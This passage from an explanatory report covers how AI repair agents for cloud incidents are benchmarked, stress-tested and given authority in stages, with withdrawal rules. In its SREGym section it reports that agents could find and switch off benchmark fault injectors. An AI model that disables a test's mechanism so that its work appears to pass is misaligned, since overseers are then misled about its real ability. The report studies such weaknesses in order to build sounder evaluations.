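A test of transfer has to leave out each fault type in turn. *CAPABLE* (2026) describes such a test for robot arms with faulty joints. It leaves faults in one of six joints out of training, then tests the policy on those faults without further training, and repeats this for each joint on eight tasks. The researchers also kept one joint out of their main experiment and fixed all the settings without looking at its results. This matters because a team that keeps adjusting its method to do better on a held-out fault is gradually training on it.

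The closest equivalent in cloud operations is an experiment by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 23 tasks from the AIOpsLab benchmark and tested it on the other 63, which they described as covering unseen fault types. Its success rate rose from 33.7% to 42.9%. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%, which is one task fewer out of the 63.

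Even the improvement from training is uncertain evidence of transfer, because about 15 of the 63 tasks appear to involve fault types that were also in the training set. Training added about six successes, all of which could have come from those 15 tasks. In most AIOpsLab tasks, the agent has to detect, locate or explain a fault, not repair it, and the training rewarded good diagnostic steps. The result is modest evidence that skill in diagnosis can carry over to new faults, but little evidence about whether the resulting repairs would be safe.

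A perfect result would still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a policy did no harm on any of eight fault types, each left out of training in turn. However many incidents each type contains, this is a sample of eight for predicting a ninth type, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm there is 31%. Even that figure assumes the ninth type is drawn at random from the same source as the others, but researchers usually choose types they can inject.

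### What benchmarks for repair agents measure

AIOpsLab and ITBench, on which Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, mostly inject a single fault into an otherwise quiet system. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) criticised both for letting agents find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. They also objected to benchmarks that use tools such as Chaos Mesh to create symptoms, because the only complete repair may be to stop the tool. Their benchmark hides its fault injectors and, where possible, creates actual defects, such as a wrong port number or a failing disk.

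SREGym's 90 problems include some with several faults and some with metastable failures. One metastable problem gives each request only 50 milliseconds to finish and allows 30 retries. It then sends 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloads the processor, which starts a storm of retries. Across these problems, no agent identified both the retry settings and the resource shortage that together kept the failure going.

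The table compares problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench with 13 that involve new kinds of failure. In the last column of each group, a run passes only if the diagnosis is correct and the repair succeeds.

| Agent | Older problems: diagnosed | Repaired | Both | New failures: diagnosed | Repaired | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% | 83.3% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
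| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 71.6% | 60.8% | 38.5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 76.5% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 25.6% | 41.0% | 15.4% |

All three agents correctly diagnosed the new failures at about half the rate of the old ones or less, but Claude Code repaired both equally often. Clark and colleagues found that agents often match a symptom to a repair that happens to work, or keep trying repairs until one does. This is encouraging if failed attempts are harmless, but much less so if one can start a cascade. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, because a failing disk may be harder to diagnose than a wrong setting. The sample of 13 problems is small, and Claude Code's combined score on the new failures rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances.

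R2Act separates diagnosis from the choice of repair. When the strongest language models could look up similar incidents, they named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. For example, a model might restart a service that could not find another service's address, which would not fix the address lookup. A fixed rule that received the correct diagnosis and applied one repair per fault type chose a valid repair in 59.9% of cases, about as often as the best model.

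In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on overlapping faults. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and called the agent every two minutes. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. The written runbook repaired the most faults, at 2.4%. Repair rates were low partly because the schedule removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, so an agent could choose the right repair and still be too late. One agent's average score was higher when there were fewer faults, but those runs also differed in other ways.

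SRE-Marathon also measures how much users suffer, as a percentage of what they would suffer if nobody did anything. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model scored above 100%, and the worst reached 150.5%. The runbook had the best repair rate but scored 111%, so it left users worse off than no action would have. One agent apparently carried out no repairs but scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with another, so small differences in this measure may be due to chance.

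| Benchmark | Recent repair results | Harm to healthy services | Fault types kept out of training | Several faults at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 9 of 13 (STRATUS) | No separate score | Only in the experiment by Yang and colleagues | Rarely |
| ITBench | 9 of 18 (STRATUS) | No separate score | No | Rarely |
| MicroRemed | 71% to 96% (Zhang and colleagues' model) | No | No | No |
| R2Act | Up to 60.3% valid choices | No separate score | No | No |
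| SREGym | 40.4% to 78.5% | Partly, by checking that the system is healthy again | New kinds of failure, but no controlled split | In some problems |
| SRE-Marathon | At most 2.4% | Yes, through out-of-scope actions and the effect on users | No | Yes |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the tasks and time limits differ. The agents in SREGym and SRE-Marathon used models that had been surpassed by October 2026, so newer models may do better.

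No benchmark in the table includes all three of controlled tests on unseen fault types, overlapping faults, and a measure of harm. None of their repair scores gives credit for handing an unfamiliar fault to a person, so a policy that correctly stops can score the same as one that tries a repair and fails. The benchmarks' applications have at most a few dozen services, and their runs are too short to catch a repair whose harm appears 15 hours later.

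### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random fault injection can easily miss a failure that needs several unlucky events in a row. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). The method uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances, while the system under test stays fixed:

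1. Start the simulator with the policy in control.
2. At each step, choose a disturbance, such as a lost connection or a rise in traffic, and add the logarithm of its probability to the score.
3. If the run ends without a failure, subtract a penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing.
4. Repeat, spending more runs on the choices that have scored best so far.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to failure gets the best score. Suppose a service fails if two cables break, with a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. It also fails if maintenance (0.1), a failover (0.02) and a traffic peak (0.2) coincide, with a combined probability of 0.0004. The scores are −11.5 and −7.8, so the search selects the three ordinary events. The learned opponents in the power-grid experiments, by contrast, searched for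 the most harmful attack.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Without access to the system's internal state, the method found more near-collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. A similar search could test a recovery policy against combinations too numerous to try one by one.

The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. It might have found the combination of maintenance, failover and peak traffic behind the November outage, but only if the simulator's servers locked up under load. Unlike clean trials, a search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because it doesn't sample disturbances as they occur in live operation.

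### Injecting faults into the live system

Engineers can avoid a simulator's errors by causing faults in the real service. Netflix began doing this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down servers at random. *Automating Chaos Experiments in Production* (2019), by Ali Basiri, Lorin Hochstein and colleagues, describes a later, more controlled system that sends a small share of users to an experimental group of servers and an equal share to a control group. The system injects a fault into the experimental group and automatically stops the experiment if users there do noticeably worse than those in the control group.

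In the earlier example of a hundred servers, engineers could isolate five servers that share four units of load. Shutting one down would raise the load on the others from 80% to 100%. If a hidden defect makes servers lock up at 95% load, all four would fail, but only 5% of users would lose service. The engineers would learn about the limit without having suspected the defect, and could see whether the policy sheds load or keeps restarting servers. The test would also run on the real hardware, unlike the load tests that missed Microsoft's defect.

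Because the barrier around the test group keeps it from overloading its neighbours, the test can't show how the policy behaves when redirected traffic spreads a defect across regions. If engineers open the barrier to find out, they risk causing the outage they want to prevent. They also have to check that the barrier works, because Microsoft's partitions failed in November.

### Running the policy without letting it act

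In shadow running, the policy receives live measurements and records what it would do, while engineers or existing software handle the incident. This tests it on real faults, including new ones, without putting customers at risk. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the policy had acted.

Suppose the policy agrees with the engineers in 900 of 1,000 incidents, and their repairs worked in 95% of those. Nobody knows whether the policy's choice would have worked in the other 100, so its overall success rate could be from 85.5% to 95.5%. The range is wider for sequences of repairs. If the policy has a 95% chance of agreeing with the engineers at each step, independently of the other steps, it will match all the steps of a ten-step repair in about 60% of incidents.

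A shadow policy's agreement with the existing automation can also be misleading. On 12 November, a shadow policy that chose to redirect users would have matched the automation exactly. Reviewers should therefore compare the policy's choices with what later turned out to be right, as well as with what the operator did at the time.

A simulator can supply some of the missing consequences. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that tests each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the service. The copy replays five minutes of recent measurements and follows the effects of the repair for 60 simulated seconds. GuardedAct then carries out the repair or refers it to a person. The researchers injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into one test application. They defined collateral damage as the share of previously unaffected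 services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Incidents recovered | Collateral damage | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with unrestricted repairs | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Written runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Typed repairs without rehearsal | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Referring a random 35% of the typed repairs to people would have cut the damage to about 9.2%, assuming those people caused none. GuardedAct's lower figure suggests that the rehearsal and its risk scores helped pick out the dangerous repairs. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that the copy can't capture everything about the live system and relies on a complete map of dependencies.

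### Granting authority one action at a time

A staged release gives the policy more authority as evidence accumulates, separately for each kind of repair. Success with restarts doesn't show that the policy can safely redirect traffic, so each has to earn its own promotion. An operator might use the following invented criteria for restarting a server:

| Stage | What the policy may do | Evidence for promotion |
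|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record its choice | 300 incidents without a choice that reviewers consider dangerous |
| Approval | Restart a server if an engineer agrees | 300 restarts without harm to another service, some of them at peak load and during maintenance |
| One zone | Restart up to two servers at a time without approval | 3,000 restarts without such harm |
| All zones | Do the same in each zone, under a shared limit | No further promotion |

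The earlier formula gives an upper bound of 1% after 300 clean restarts and 0.1% after 3,000. The count has to start again when the policy begins to act alone, because engineers help keep the record clean while they supervise the policy. If they refused ten dangerous restarts during the approval stage, the record of completed restarts would omit them, so the operator should count refusals as well.

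Redirecting traffic needs stricter rules because one mistake can take down a region. A team can't collect the millions of failure-free trials that would justify giving the policy full authority, so it might let the policy redirect traffic only within an isolated zone and require approval for anything wider.

The operator also needs rules for withdrawing a policy's authority. A single repair that spreads a failure beyond its zone should be enough to withdraw it. That rule would be too strict for minor harm, because a policy that causes minor harm in one restart out of 1,000, and makes 1,000 restarts a day, would lose its authority on 63% of days. For minor harm, it might be better to withdraw authority after four harmful restarts in the last 1,000. A given batch of 1,000 restarts would have about a 2% chance of triggering this rule if the true rate stayed at one in 1,000, and about a 99% chance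 if the rate rose to one in 100.

A change to the system is another reason to withdraw authority, because the old record may no longer apply. But an operator who reset the count after every software release would never promote the policy on a service with 50 releases a week. The operator could reset the count only after changes to the parts that a repair affects, but may not know which changes those are. Few people, for example, would have expected Microsoft's July change to make redirecting users dangerous.

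Withdrawing the policy's permission to act also has to work during an outage. One way is to make the permission expire every few minutes unless a separate system renews it. If that system fails, the policy stops acting even when nobody can reach its off switch. However, a large outage could also disable the renewal system and leave the service without automatic repairs when it needs them most.
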